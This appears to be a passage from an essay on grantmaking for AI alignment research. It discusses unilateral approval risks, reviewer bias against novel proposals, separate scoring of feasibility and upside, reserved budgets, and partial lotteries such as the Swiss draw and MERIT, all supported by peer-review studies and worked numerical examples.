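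Still, the result shifts the burden of proof to defenders of golden tickets, who often assume that an enthusiastic minority sees what the majority misses. In the best available test of that assumption, Wang found that enthusiasm didn't improve predictions of later citations beyond those based on the average score. Supporters of a neglected agenda need some other reason to trust the lone enthusiast, such as a record of correct predictions or expertise that the rest of the panel lacks. Reviewers' bias against novel work could be another, if it makes the majority's low scores unreliable.

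### When one optimist can do harm

Trusting a lone supporter is riskier when a project could do harm than when it could only waste money. Lewars warns that a harmful project needs approval from only the most optimistic large funder, and the same is true of evaluators with their own budgets. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse.

A simple model shows how much the decision rule matters. Suppose a harmful project has a true value of −1 and a good one +1. Twelve evaluators each estimate the value of both projects, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. Each evaluator then has a 16% chance of mistaking the harmful project for a good one, and the same chance of mistaking the good project for a harmful one.

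| Rule for twelve evaluators | Chance that the harmful project goes ahead | Chance that the good project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One supporter suffices | 87% | almost 100% |
| One objector can veto | almost 0% | 13% |
| Six objectors can veto | 0.1% | 99% |
| The average estimate must be positive | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

If any one evaluator can veto a grant, the most pessimistic evaluator decides, which is as bad as letting any one evaluator approve a grant. Averaging the evaluators' judgements works best here, and requiring half the panel to agree to a veto works almost as well.

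Averaging does so well partly because the evaluators in the model make independent mistakes and all have the same information. In a small field, where people read the same arguments, twelve evaluators could share one mistake, and an average would not correct it. Averaging could also lead a funder to reject a valuable project if Ana is the only one who can understand it. A funder might therefore want to fund a project that has only one supporter when the worst outcome is wasted money, but require wider agreement when someone raises a serious risk of harm.

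A single score can't distinguish between these cases. Ben's 1 for project F could mean he thinks that the theory is pointless or that it would help companies build dangerous systems. A funder that lets evaluators object only on grounds of harm, as suggested above for camps with separate budgets, should therefore ask about harm separately.

The number of objections needed to veto a project should depend on how bad the harm would be. In the model, a veto that needed only four of the twelve evaluators would stop almost every harmful project, but would also stop 11% of the good ones. A funder might accept that loss for research that could help someone build a weapon, but it would be harder to justify for a paper that might slightly speed up ordinary AI development.

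Grants that one person can approve quickly need the most care. According to Manifund, SFF has around 40 "speculators" who can approve small grants between rounds, each with a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. If all 40 considered the harmful project in the model, at least one would almost certainly approve it. In practice only a few speculators look closely at any one application, but if one refuses, the applicant may find another who approves. Habryka offers funders a similar scheme on Lightcone Commons, with options ranging from a manual review of each grant to no review. A funder could use the quickest option by default but require a second opinion on a short list of risky subjects.

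Evaluators can also correct for the curse themselves. In the model, the most optimistic of twelve evaluators overestimates a project's value by about 1.6 standard deviations on average. An evaluator who learns they are a project's only supporter should lower their estimate and ask the others why they declined. SFF's evaluators can do this in meetings and shared notes. Lightcone Commons makes discussion optional, though Habryka expects funders to send less money through evaluators who avoid it.

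SFC's advisory panel resembles a separate check for harm, since SFC consults it when people disagree about whether a grant would do more harm than good. It would be a better check if SFC excluded organisations that compete with the applicant and announced in advance how many objections would stop a grant.

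## Correcting for reviewers' bias against novel work

In the earlier example, Ana gave the foundational project F a 10, while Ben and Carla each gave it a 1. Ana's support should count for more if the other two marked F down because it was unfamiliar. Scientists often complain that reviewers do this, and several research teams have tested whether this is true. These teams usually measure novelty, meaning how far a project or paper departs from earlier work, by looking for unusual combinations of keywords or references.

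### How novel proposals fare

The closest thing to a controlled test of bias against novel work took place at a US medical school that was funding research on hormonal diseases. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, recruited 142 of the school's researchers as reviewers and randomly assigned each of them 15 of the 150 proposals. The reviewers worked alone, didn't know who had written the proposals, and scored each one from 1 to 10 for its likely impact.

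A librarian tagged the proposals with standard medical keywords. Boudreau and colleagues measured each proposal's novelty by the share of its keyword pairs that no published paper had combined. By their estimate, going from the least novel proposal to the most novel lowered the score by 2.67 points (standard error 0.64), which is about one standard deviation of all the scores. The most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of the gap. Among the least novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score.

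Boudreau and colleagues randomized who reviewed each proposal but couldn't randomize its novelty, so they adjusted for the author's record, the topic, the length of the proposal and other factors. They could do this only for applicants from inside the university, which left 689 of the 2,130 scores. The most novel proposals may still have been worse in ways the adjustments missed.

The EU set up the European Research Council (ERC) in 2007 to back "high risk/high gain" research, so it should be more favourable to novel work than most funders are. Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022), in *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, analysed 8,717 applications from its first seven years. They couldn't see the proposals, so they checked whether each applicant had recently published a paper among the most novel 1% in its field. Applicants with such a paper were less likely to win a grant,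 even after allowing for how highly cited they were. The penalty was larger for early-career researchers. Those who reached the second stage and lost went on to publish less novel work, perhaps because they had concluded that novelty wouldn't be rewarded.

Part of the penalty may come from how panels judge track records. In the first stage, each ERC panel reviews 100 to 200 applications and probably relies on quick signals such as citation counts and journal prestige. In *Bias against Novelty in Science* (2017), Wang, Veugelers and Stephan showed that these signals undervalue novel papers. Novel papers' citation counts vary more than those of other papers, their citations arrive later, and the extra citations come from other fields. In a summary for Social Science Space, they report that highly novel papers appeared in journals with an 18% lower Impact Factor, a measure of how many citations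 a journal's papers receive. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to become clearly more likely than others to be among the most cited.

The delay is also a reason for caution about the golden-ticket study (by a different Wang), which measured success mainly by citations over two years. The panel average did even better against lone supporters over the other periods he tried, but nearly all of the study's papers, which date from 2017 to 2024, are too recent to have nine years of citations.

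### Novelty, risk and the evidence from journals

A novel project isn't always risky. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, give the example of the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, which contradicted decades of medical teaching but could be tested with a fairly simple experiment. They studied risk in 103,164 funding periods of R01 grants, the standard research grants of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), between 1980 and 2015. The NIH renewed 45% of these grants when they ran out. The table compares the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth on each of four measures.

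| Measure of risk | What a high score means | Difference in renewal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | The grant's papers included both very highly cited and rarely cited ones | −9.5 percentage points |
| Disruption | Later researchers cited the work but not the work it built on | −11.1 points |
| Pivoting | The investigator combined keywords that were new to their own research | −6.9 points |
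| Standing out | The investigator combined keywords that nobody else funded through the same panel was using | −4.0 points |

These differences remain after controlling for the investigator's age, record and institution, but they are still correlations. Azoulay and Greenblatt also had to infer risk from the papers from the previous grant, because they couldn't read the renewal proposals.

But they found that the NIH was more likely to renew grants that had produced novel work, and the advantage was about as large as the penalty for risk.

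Journals also seem to favor novel work. *Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) covers about 27,000 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals in the life and physical sciences, including rejected ones. The journals accepted the most novel fifth 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth (95% interval 3.3 to 8.6), and the average acceptance rate was 32%. Editors were largely responsible, since reviewers showed no strong preference overall. At *Cell*, a leading biology journal, editors sent the most novel fifth out for review 14.5 points more often.

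Journals favored familiar work even more, accepting the most conventional fifth of manuscripts 19.9 percentage points more often than the least conventional fifth. A manuscript could score highly on both novelty and conventionality by adding a few very unusual combinations of references to a mostly standard list. This suggests a foundational proposal would do better if the applicant connected it to literature the reviewers already know. The research sponsors in the Alignment Project's second stage could help applicants do this.

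Reviewers didn't disagree more about novel manuscripts than about others, as Wadley notes in a University of Michigan article on the study. Boudreau and colleagues also found that scores for novel proposals were no more spread out than scores for others. A funder that looks for proposals that split reviewers therefore can't assume those proposals are novel.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Journal reviewers and NIH reviewers judging renewals can examine results, while the medical school's reviewers had little more than a written idea to judge. Teplitskiy and colleagues point to a theory that novel ideas do well when researchers have results to persuade sceptics. The studies also define novelty differently. Azoulay and Greenblatt counted a keyword pair as novel if it had first appeared in print within the previous three years, so work in a fashionable new area would qualify.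 Boudreau and colleagues counted only pairs that nobody had published.

Reviewers therefore probably mark down untested proposals that depart furthest from earlier work, though they don't seem to dislike novelty in general. Some foundational alignment research is both untested and far from earlier work, because it starts from an unfamiliar idea and may have no results for years.

### Reviewers who know the subject

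Giving each proposal to people who know its subject, an obvious response, may lower its score. At the medical school, reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own research, with a difference of about one point out of ten between the closest and the most distant reviewers. Proposals were assigned to reviewers at random, so closeness must have caused the difference. (Wang's golden-ticket study reports this finding backwards.) Boudreau and colleagues think that specialists notice more faults. They found no sign that specialists were protecting their own work from competitors or were harsher on novel proposals than on others.

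Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found that NIH reviewers favoured projects in their own area but were also better at judging them. She counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good researchers get more citations, so to separate closeness from quality she compared applicants who had been cited by the same number of panel members but by different numbers of long-serving members, who have more influence than temporary ones. In *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, an earlier draft covering almost 100,000 applications, Li (2013) estimated that each additional long-serving member who had cited the applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1%. This was the same effect as improving the application's quality by a quarter of a standard deviation.

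Li could check the reviewers' judgement even on rejected applications, because many applicants had nearly finished the research and published it anyway. Panels with close reviewers were better at picking work that later earned many citations. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) gives her estimate that excluding close reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by about 3%, because the benefit of their expertise is slightly larger than the harm from their favouritism.

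The two studies found effects in opposite directions, possibly because NIH reviewers know who the applicants are and discuss them in a meeting, while the medical school's reviewers did neither. Li's measure also picks out applicants whose work the reviewer had found worth citing, so it partly reflects the reviewer's respect for them.

Her model shows when a biased expert is still worth consulting. Suppose a panel should fund a project if its expected quality is above U, the value of spending the money elsewhere. A reviewer who gains B whenever their own field wins a grant will recommend any project whose expected quality is above U − B. The panel still learns something from the recommendation if B is small, but should ignore it if B is so large that the reviewer would recommend almost anything. An alignment funder can look for a bias this large in a reviewer's record. Someone who has backed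 nearly every proposal from their own agenda adds little information by backing another.

### Which way the bias runs in alignment

None of these studies covers alignment proposals, so a funder has to reason by analogy. A proposal on tiling agents, the theory of systems that rewrite themselves, combines ideas that most machine learning researchers have never seen together. A machine learning panel may treat it as the medical reviewers treated the most novel fifth of their proposals. Agent foundations researchers may consider the same proposal routine. They might favour it if they know and respect the applicant, or find more faults in it than an outsider would.

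Empirical work could suffer in the same way. A panel of theorists might undervalue an unusual experiment on large models because they can't tell which engineering problems are hard. Before correcting for bias, a funder therefore has to consider how unfamiliar a proposal is to its reviewers, more than how novel it is compared with all published research.

Bias against novel work probably hurts applicants without a reputation most. The ERC's penalty for novelty was larger for early-career researchers. The NIH's penalty for risk was generally larger for new investigators and smaller for members of the National Academy of Sciences. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (Ke, Pan and Mao, 2025) summarises research which found that Japan's competitive grants favoured novel work only when it came from high-status scientists. A machine learning panel may give a fair hearing to a well-known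 professor with a strange idea about agency but dismiss the same idea from an independent researcher.

A funder can measure the bias in its own panels. Suppose UK AISI had sent each of the Alignment Project's 101 shortlisted proposals to two randomly chosen reviewers who work on the proposal's agenda and two who work on a different one. If the 404 scores had been as noisy as those at the medical school, UK AISI could have detected an average gap between the two groups of about half a point on a ten-point scale. It could then have compared the gap for theoretical proposals with the gap for empirical ones.

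### Telling bias from sound judgement

A low score for a novel proposal may be correct, since many new ideas fail. Boudreau and colleagues did not observe which proposals succeeded, and they accept that the most novel ones may have been worse on average.

Azoulay and Greenblatt use later results to argue that the NIH's penalty for risk is too large. If reviewers hold risky grants to a higher standard, renewed risky grants should do better than renewed safe ones. Patents cited papers from the riskier renewed grants more often, but on one of the four measures the difference reversed after adjusting for how productive the earlier grant had been.

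Unbiased reviewers could produce the same pattern. Suppose the values of safe grants are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of risky grants with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 2. Reviewers who can see each grant's true value renew every grant worth more than zero. They renew 50% of the safe grants and 40% of the risky ones, but the renewed risky grants are worth 1.4 on average, compared with 0.8 for the safe ones. Reviewers apply the same standard to both groups, and the renewed risky grants do better because more of them are far above it.

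Azoulay and Greenblatt have a second argument that doesn't depend on averages. On two of their measures, the penalty for risk was larger for more novel research. Reviewers know least about the value of such research, so trying it should teach the most, and a sensible funder would tolerate more risk in it. The finding makes it more likely that the penalty is excessive, but doesn't show by how much.

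Individual cases are hard to interpret too. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects, one of which was a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. The reviewers liked the other two but unanimously opposed this one, because they thought the new DNA would almost never find its matching sequence. The NIH gave him the grant and advised him to drop that project, but he put nearly all his effort into it. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, in *NIH Peer Review*, quote the reviewers of his 1984 renewal: "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." Capecchi shared a Nobel prize for the work in 2007.

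The first reviewers were wrong, but that doesn't show they were biased. They had a specific scientific objection, and we rarely hear about similarly risky projects that failed. Success may even have been as unlikely as they thought, though they would still have been wrong to recommend dropping the project if a success would be valuable enough.

An alignment funder should ask reviewers to explain low scores. If the reason is a claim about the project itself, such as that a proof relies on a component nobody could train, the applicant can answer it and another expert can check it. A lack of preliminary results is weaker evidence against a project, because a new theoretical project may have none. If reviewers from the project's own agenda also expect it to fail, the funder should take that seriously, since those reviewers have more reason than most to want it to succeed.

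Another common objection would be that the whole agenda is misguided. A funder might give foundational research only 30% of its budget because it doubts the agenda. If reviewers then mark down each foundational proposal for the same reason, the doubt counts twice. The funder can avoid this by asking reviewers to assume that the agenda is worth pursuing and to judge how much each project would contribute to it.

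### Matching panels to agendas

Li's results support sending proposals to reviewers from the same agenda, but the funder must then compare scores carefully. If specialists judge the foundational proposals and generalists judge the empirical ones, the foundational proposals could lose up to a point because specialists find more faults. The simplest solution is to rank proposals only against others that the same panel reviewed. Boudreau and colleagues suggest adjusting scores by formula for each reviewer's usual severity and distance from the topic. This requires each reviewer to score enough proposals for the funder to estimate that reviewer's severity.

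In a field as small as agent foundations, many potential reviewers will have worked with the applicants or competed with them. Reviewers from neighbouring fields can help. Novel papers earn their extra citations outside their home field, so people in other fields who might use a result may see value in it that its own specialists miss. For a proposal on debate, such a reviewer could be a complexity theorist who has never worked on alignment. The Research Council of Norway also recommends diverse panels, along with limiting reviewers' workloads and teaching them about the bias against novelty.

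Teaching reviewers about the bias takes little effort, but reminders alone don't seem to work. The ERC's governing council reminded panel members at an introductory meeting that the mission was high risk and high gain, but applicants with novel records still did worse. A later panel member advised people not to be fooled by the slogan and to remember feasibility. Hiding applicants' names isn't enough either. The medical school hid them, and its reviewers still gave the most novel proposals low scores. Hiding names might still protect unknown applicants from comparisons with famous ones.

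### Scoring upside separately from feasibility

Reviewers who give a single score seem to focus on what could go wrong. Gallo and Schmaling, in *Peer review* (2022), asked experienced reviewers to score proposals from mock comments that varied in the risks and weaknesses they described. A proposal's risks predicted its scores more strongly than its strengths did.

A funder can instead estimate a project's chance of success and the value of that success, then multiply the two. Suppose an attempt to prove a theorem has a 5% chance of success and would be worth 100 units if it succeeded, while an experiment has an 80% chance and would be worth 3. Their expected values are 5 and 2.4, so the funder should prefer the theorem.

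For the second question, reviewers should express the value of success as a multiple of what a typical successful project achieves, with no upper limit. If they rated it from 1 to 10 instead, the theorem could get no more than 10. Multiplying by 5% would give 0.5, less than the experiment's 2.4.

Asking reviewers separate questions won't help much if the panel then combines the answers informally. NIH reviewers already assess innovation separately from the soundness of the approach, but the full panel then votes on a single overall score, and in that vote reviewers can again favor safer work. The funder should instead multiply the separate answers itself.

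A serious weakness of this method is that few people can reliably tell a 5% chance from a 2% one. At 2%, the theorem is worth only 2 units and the experiment ranks higher. An enthusiast can also push any project to the top by claiming that success would be worth a thousand units. The two scores are most useful for identifying proposals that deserve a second look, when the funder can ask reviewers to defend their numbers. In a 2023 essay for the think tank Brookings, the economist Pierre Azoulay proposed four randomised trials of ways to reduce the NIH's penalty for risk. An alignment funder could run a small trial of its own by asking half its reviewers for a single score and the other half for two.

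### Collecting scores before discussion

Discussion tends to lower scores more than it raises them. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* reports experiments in which 369 evaluators from seven universities scored 97 projects, saw other people's scores and could then revise their own. The experimenters controlled whether those scores were higher or lower. Evaluators were more likely to lower their scores after seeing critical ones than to raise them after seeing favourable ones. One of the earlier studies that Wang reviews found that discussion moved about one application in ten across the funding line, more often down than up.

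This affects proposals with one enthusiastic supporter more than proposals that everybody mildly likes. If Ana hears from Ben and Carla before she has written down her score, the funder may never learn that she would have given F a 10. The funder should collect every score and its reasons before reviewers discuss the proposals, and keep the scores from before and after the discussion. A reviewer who changes a score should explain what they learned, such as an error in a proof. Noticing that the others were less keen is not a good reason to lower a score.

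Both funding systems described earlier could adopt this easily. The Survival and Flourishing Fund could save the first version of each evaluator's curves. On Lightcone Commons, the openness that discourages gaming also exposes evaluators to other people's doubts. The organisers could therefore hide the funding orders until everyone had submitted a first version, then reveal them all.

The medical school's reviewers gave lower scores to the most novel proposals even though they never spoke to one another. Collecting scores before discussion preserves dissenting opinions, but it doesn't help a proposal that every reviewer has independently dismissed as strange.

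### Reserving money

A reserved budget can help even when reviewers remain biased. Suppose a machine learning panel takes two points off every foundational proposal's score. In open competition, most of them would lose to empirical proposals. In a competition limited to foundational research, the deduction applies equally to every proposal, so the ranking doesn't change.

Schemes reserved for risky or novel research have had disappointing results. They are often small. In 2021 the 106 awards made through the NIH's high-risk programmes totalled only 1.8% of what it spent on R01-type grants. Funders may also be reluctant to use them. Veugelers and colleagues describe a scheme in which staff at the US National Science Foundation could fund high-risk projects without outside review, but spent only a small share of the money available. In a Swiss programme for breakthrough research, scientists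 with records of novel work were more likely than others to apply but less likely to win. In comparable French schemes, they were also more likely to apply, but no more likely to win.

The ERC was itself a reserved budget of about €7.7bn over seven years. In another paper for Brookings (2023), Paula Stephan and Chiara Franzoni doubt that special programmes can achieve their aims unless funders also reform how reviewers assess proposals.

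An alignment funder should therefore reserve money for a named agenda instead of for "high-risk research", and appoint reviewers who understand that agenda. Almost any applicant can call a project high-risk, but it is harder to pass off a red-teaming project as agent foundations. The amount should follow from the funder's earlier budget split, such as the $30m for agenda B in the example with logarithmic returns. At the end of each round, the funder should announce how much of the reserved money it left unspent and why. It can carry the money over if there were too few good proposals, but it should reconsider its choice of reviewers if they rejected nearly everything.

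Even within the reserved competition, the most novel foundational proposals compete with more conventional ones. Reviewers would probably consider a proposal to extend the existing theorems on debate safer than one for an entirely new definition of agency. Scoring upside and feasibility separately is especially useful here, because reviewers may agree that the new definition will probably fail but disagree enormously about how much it would be worth if it succeeded.

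## Deciding whether to draw lots

The last proposal a funder can afford often scores barely higher than the first one it rejects. If that gap is mostly luck, the panel is already choosing between them mostly by chance, without meaning to. Some funders now use chance openly in partial lotteries, where reviewers screen the proposals and a draw decides among some of those that remain.

### How much depends on who reviews

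Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011), in *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*, measured how much luck affected funding decisions at Australia's main medical research fund. They used panel members' scores for 2,705 proposals from 2009, of which 620 won grants. For each proposal, they simulated panels by drawing at random from its real panel's scores, so that one member's score might count twice and another's not at all. They then checked whether the proposal stayed on the same side of the funding line.

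| Result across the imaginary panels | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Always above the line | 255 |
| Won a grant, but sometimes fell below the line | 365 |
| Lost, but sometimes rose above the line | 423 |
| Always below the line | 1,662 |

Of the 620 winners, 59% would sometimes have lost with a slightly different panel. That figure includes proposals that fell below the funding line in only a few of the imaginary panels, so it doesn't mean a typical winner was more likely than not to lose. But the study probably understates the role of luck, because the real panel members had all heard the same discussion, usually led by two of them. Graves and colleagues suspected that two independent panels would disagree more.

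They also describe an experiment in which new reviewers judged 75 proposals that the US National Science Foundation had funded and 75 that it had rejected. The new reviewers reversed a quarter of the decisions. Tossing a coin would have reversed about half, so the reviewers' agreement with the original decisions was roughly midway between chance and perfect.

Individual reviewers agree much less than panels do. *To Apply or Not to Apply* cites a large study that put agreement between individual reviewers at 0.15 to 0.2, where 0 means that two reviewers' scores are unrelated and 1 means that they match. If individual agreement is 0.2, a standard formula predicts agreement of 0.5 between the average scores of two four-person panels, and 0.73 between those of two eleven-person panels.

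A funder could therefore respond to noise by adding reviewers. In the Australian data, panels of eleven cost about A$18,500, or 3% of an average grant, for each extra proposal that ended up clearly above or below the funding line. This is harder in agent foundations, where there may not be eleven qualified people with no ties to the applicant.

### Whether better scores predict better research

Reviewers could agree with one another and still be wrong about which projects will succeed. Li and Agha (2015), a study reproduced in Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?*, followed 137,215 R01 grants that the NIH made between 1980 and 2008. They compared grants reviewed by the same panel in the same year, adjusting for the applicant's record, experience and institution. A score about ten percentile points worse went with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications.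 Scores predicted these outcomes especially well among the very best-reviewed proposals.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, analyzed the same data and were much more pessimistic about the scores. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores in the top 20 percentiles, because the NIH now rarely funds grants with worse scores. Scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations. A grant from the more-cited half had a better score than one from the less-cited half only 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a percentile score of zero, the best possible, 17% produced no citations.

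Wang reports that Lauer and colleagues (2015) got a similar result for 6,873 grants from the NIH's heart, lung and blood institute. The equivalent figure was 52% when they used scores to predict which grants would lead to a paper in the most-cited 10%.

Li and Agha and their critics can both be right. Citations vary so much between grants (in the full data the average was 291 and the standard deviation 574) that a real difference between two groups reveals very little about any one grant. Fang and colleagues found that even within the top 20 percentiles, a score ten points better was associated with about 96 more citations. They warn that some of this difference comes from the grants' dates, since more recent grants tended to have better scores and recent papers attract more citations. Li and Agha avoided that problem by comparing grants from the same year.

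Their estimate gives a rough measure of what a funder loses by drawing lots. Suppose a funder can support half of the proposals in the top 20 percentiles. The better-scored half would average five points better than a random half, which is worth about 8% more citations. If the draw covers a band only five points wide, the loss is about 2%. So a draw among near ties loses very little, but a draw among the whole top fifth is worthwhile only if it saves something elsewhere.

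All of these studies followed only grants that won. Scores might look uninformative because the panel had already removed the proposals it thought worst. *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures* (Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues, 2014) found a moderate correlation between scores and later citations in a smaller sample, but it too could follow only the 227 projects that won out of 2,063 applications. Wang's test with rejected conference papers avoids this problem, and in that test the panel average clearly beat a lottery. A funder with a few extra places should therefore not assume that scores below its funding line are meaningless.

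### The arguments for a draw

Graves and colleagues suggested that panels could sort proposals into certain winners, certain losers and a middle group to be decided by lottery. Fang and Casadevall argued for lotteries more fully in *Research Funding* (2016). They wanted reviewers to identify the proposals worth funding, and the winners to be chosen from these by lottery. They expected this to reduce bias, make the process more transparent and allow for the impossibility of forecasting how research will turn out. In their paper with Bowen, they added that reviewers would save time if they only had to identify the top 20% of proposals.

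Avin argued in 2019 that randomisation protects unconventional work. For foundational research, this is the most important argument for a lottery, but it holds only if unconventional proposals get into the draw. Suppose reviewers take two points off every unconventional proposal. An ordinary competition funds everything that scores 8 or more, while a lottery admits everything that scores 5 or more. An unconventional proposal that deserves an 8 gets a 6, so it loses the competition but has a chance in the lottery. One that deserves a 6 gets a 4 and misses the draw, although a conventional proposal of the same quality would have qualified.

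A lower threshold for entering the lottery admits more of the proposals that biased reviewers underrate, but it also admits more weak proposals of every kind. The funder can reduce the number of weak proposals admitted by correcting the reviewers' bias first.

### What applications cost

Noise alone is a fairly weak reason to draw lots. The time applicants spend on proposals may be a better one. Graves and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on 54 of the Australian proposals and found that each proposal took a median of 22 working days. They estimated that all 2,983 proposals submitted that year took 180 years, but they divided the working days by 365. At about 220 working days a year, the total is nearly 300 years of work. Applicants bore 85% of the total cost of the competition.

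Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, model funding as a contest in which researchers prepare proposals in time they could have spent on science. In a simplified version of their model, 100 researchers have projects whose values are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The best-prepared proposals win, and effort is measured in the same units as the value of research.

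With 20 grants, a researcher whose project is worth just under 80 would put in up to about 80 units of effort to win one. The 20 researchers with better projects each have to put in about 80 to stay ahead of her. Their projects are worth 90 on average, so the average net gain per grant is only about 10.

Now suppose the best 50 proposals qualify for a draw, each with a 40% chance of a grant. The researcher just below the cut, whose project is worth 50, would spend at most 20 to qualify. The 50 who qualify spend 20 each, or 1,000 in total, which is 50 per grant. The winning projects are worth 75 on average, less than before, but the net gain per grant rises to 25.

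If the funder can afford only 10 grants, the gain per grant falls to 5 in the ordinary competition but stays at 25 in the draw. Gross and Bergstrom prove that, in general, a lottery's efficiency depends on the share of applicants who qualify, not on how many win, because applicants put in less effort when the odds are worse.

The conclusion depends on how much better the best projects are than the rest. In Gross and Bergstrom's main example, the best project is worth only four times as much as the worst. Suppose instead that half of all projects are worth at least 1.4, a fifth at least 2.2 and one in a hundred at least 10, with the pattern continuing upwards without limit. A competition that funds the top fifth then gains 2.2 per grant, while a draw among the top half gains 1.4, because too many exceptional projects lose the draw. The competition has this advantage only if reviewers can recognise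 exceptional projects. Li and Agha's finding that scores were most informative at the very top is some reason to think NIH panels could, but nobody has tested whether alignment panels can.

The model does explain why shorter application forms often fail to save researchers time. When the Australian fund halved the length of its application in 2014, researchers spent more time on it. They were still competing for the same money, so they put more work into each page.

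Alignment funders have the same problem on a smaller scale. Manifund reports that grantmaking.ai, an initiative it houses, gave away $1m in July 2026. It funded 33 of 581 applications, or about one in eighteen, with an average grant of $30,303. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that accept correction, had more than 100 applicants in its first round and made eight awards.

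Nobody has published how long the grantmaking.ai applications took. If each took one working day, the 548 unsuccessful applicants spent about two and a half years of work in total. At $400 a day, all 581 applicants together spent time worth about $232,000 competing for $1m. The average application brought in $1,721, so a person whose time is worth $400 a day would break even on average if applying took a little over four days. BlueDot Impact says its small rapid grants need a 15-minute form, which would have taken all 581 applicants about 145 hours in total.

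Reviewers endorsed 91 of the projects and screened out 143. A draw among the 91 would have given each a 36% chance of funding, but it would have saved applicants' time only if they had known in advance that an endorsement was all they needed. There were also simpler ways to reduce the wasted effort. Lightcone Commons now imports applications from grantmaking.ai, so a losing proposal is considered again without the applicant having to write any more. Funding all 91 with the same average grant would have cost $1.76m more, about a thousandth of what Manifund expects the field's main funders to give this year. If an endorsement meant that a reviewer thought a project deserved the money, which it may not have, finding another donor would have been better than drawing lots.

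### Three ways to hold the draw

A funder that wants a lottery has to decide which proposals enter and with what odds. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) introduces a method called MERIT and compares it with the two in common use. Suppose a funder can afford two of these five proposals.

| Proposal | Scores from three reviewers | Average | Range |
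|---|---|---|---|
| V | 8, 9, 10 | 9.0 | 8–10 |
| W | 5, 7, 7 | 6.3 | 5–7 |
| X | 4, 6, 7 | 5.7 | 4–7 |
| Y | 4, 5, 6 | 5.0 | 4–6 |
| Z | 1, 2, 3 | 2.0 | 1–3 |

In a draw above a threshold, the funder sets a minimum standard, rejects everything below it and gives the rest equal odds. With a threshold of 4, the funder rejects Z, whose highest score is below 4, and draws two winners from V, W, X and Y. The British Academy, the Volkswagen Foundation and New Zealand's Health Research Council use versions of this method. The method is easy to explain, but V loses half the time, even though its lowest score is higher than any other agenda's highest.

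The Swiss National Science Foundation holds its draw around the funding line. It starts by ranking the proposals on their estimated quality. With two grants to give, the line is at the second-highest estimate, which here is W's 6.3. Any proposal whose whole range is above the line wins outright, so V gets a grant. Any proposal whose whole range is below the line loses, which eliminates Y and Z. The ranges of W and X include the line, so they draw for the remaining grant. (The Swiss foundation calculates its ranges with a statistical model of how reviewers score. The highest and lowest scores stand in for them here.)

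Goldberg and colleagues designed MERIT for a funder who trusts only the ranges. The funder concludes that one proposal is better than another only if its range is entirely above the other's. If the ranges overlap, either proposal could be better, whatever their averages. V must therefore be one of the true best two, and the other could be W, X or Y, since their ranges all overlap. MERIT sets the odds to make the expected number of truly best proposals among the winners as high as possible in the worst case. V is certain to win, and W, X and Y each have a one in three chance. Giving one of them a lower chance would make the worst case worse, because that proposal could be the one that deserved the grant.

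| Method | V | W | X | Y | Average score of winners | True best two funded, in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest averages, no draw | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 7.7 | 1 |
| Draw above a threshold | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.5 | 1 |
| Swiss draw around the line | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 7.5 | 1 |
| MERIT | 100% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 7.3 | 1.33 |

With thousands of proposals, there are too many possible true rankings to check them all, so much of the paper is about finding the best odds without doing so. The software handles more than 10,000 proposals in under five minutes on a laptop. In simulations based on Swiss grants and two machine learning conferences, MERIT did about as well as the existing methods on average and better than the Swiss method in the worst case.

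If a funder sets each proposal's range by its highest and lowest scores, adding a reviewer can widen the range but never narrow it, so the funder would randomise more as it gathered more reviews. Goldberg and colleagues list other ways to build the ranges. A funder could try several reasonable weightings of its criteria and record how far each proposal's total moves, or fill in missing scores with the highest and lowest possible values. It could also use outside evidence of bias. For example, if Y were an unfamiliar foundational proposal and the funder raised the top of Y's range by one point to allow for reviewers' prejudice, Y would join the Swiss draw.

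Under every randomised method that Goldberg and colleagues studied, adding money to the round can also lower some proposal's chance of winning. A fund such as the Alignment Project, whose budget grew from £15m to £27m during its first round, would find that awkward to explain to applicants. A funder that expects late donations should fix the budget before it publishes any odds.

### When randomising can improve the choice

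The Swiss foundation justified its lottery by saying that the draw takes account of uncertainty about which proposals are better. Goldberg and colleagues prove that uncertainty alone does not justify a lottery. A funder never gains by randomising if it can assign a probability to every possible combination of true qualities and review scores, and knows how much it would value each outcome.

Once it has the scores, the funder can calculate the expected value of each possible set of winners. A lottery chooses among those sets with certain probabilities, so its expected value is a weighted average of theirs and can't be higher than the highest of them. The funder can therefore do at least as well by choosing the best set outright. If a funder thinks W is worth 6.3 and X is worth 5.7, tossing a coin between them has an expected value of 6.0, which is less than choosing W. If it thinks both are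 worth 6, tossing a coin doesn't change the expected value.

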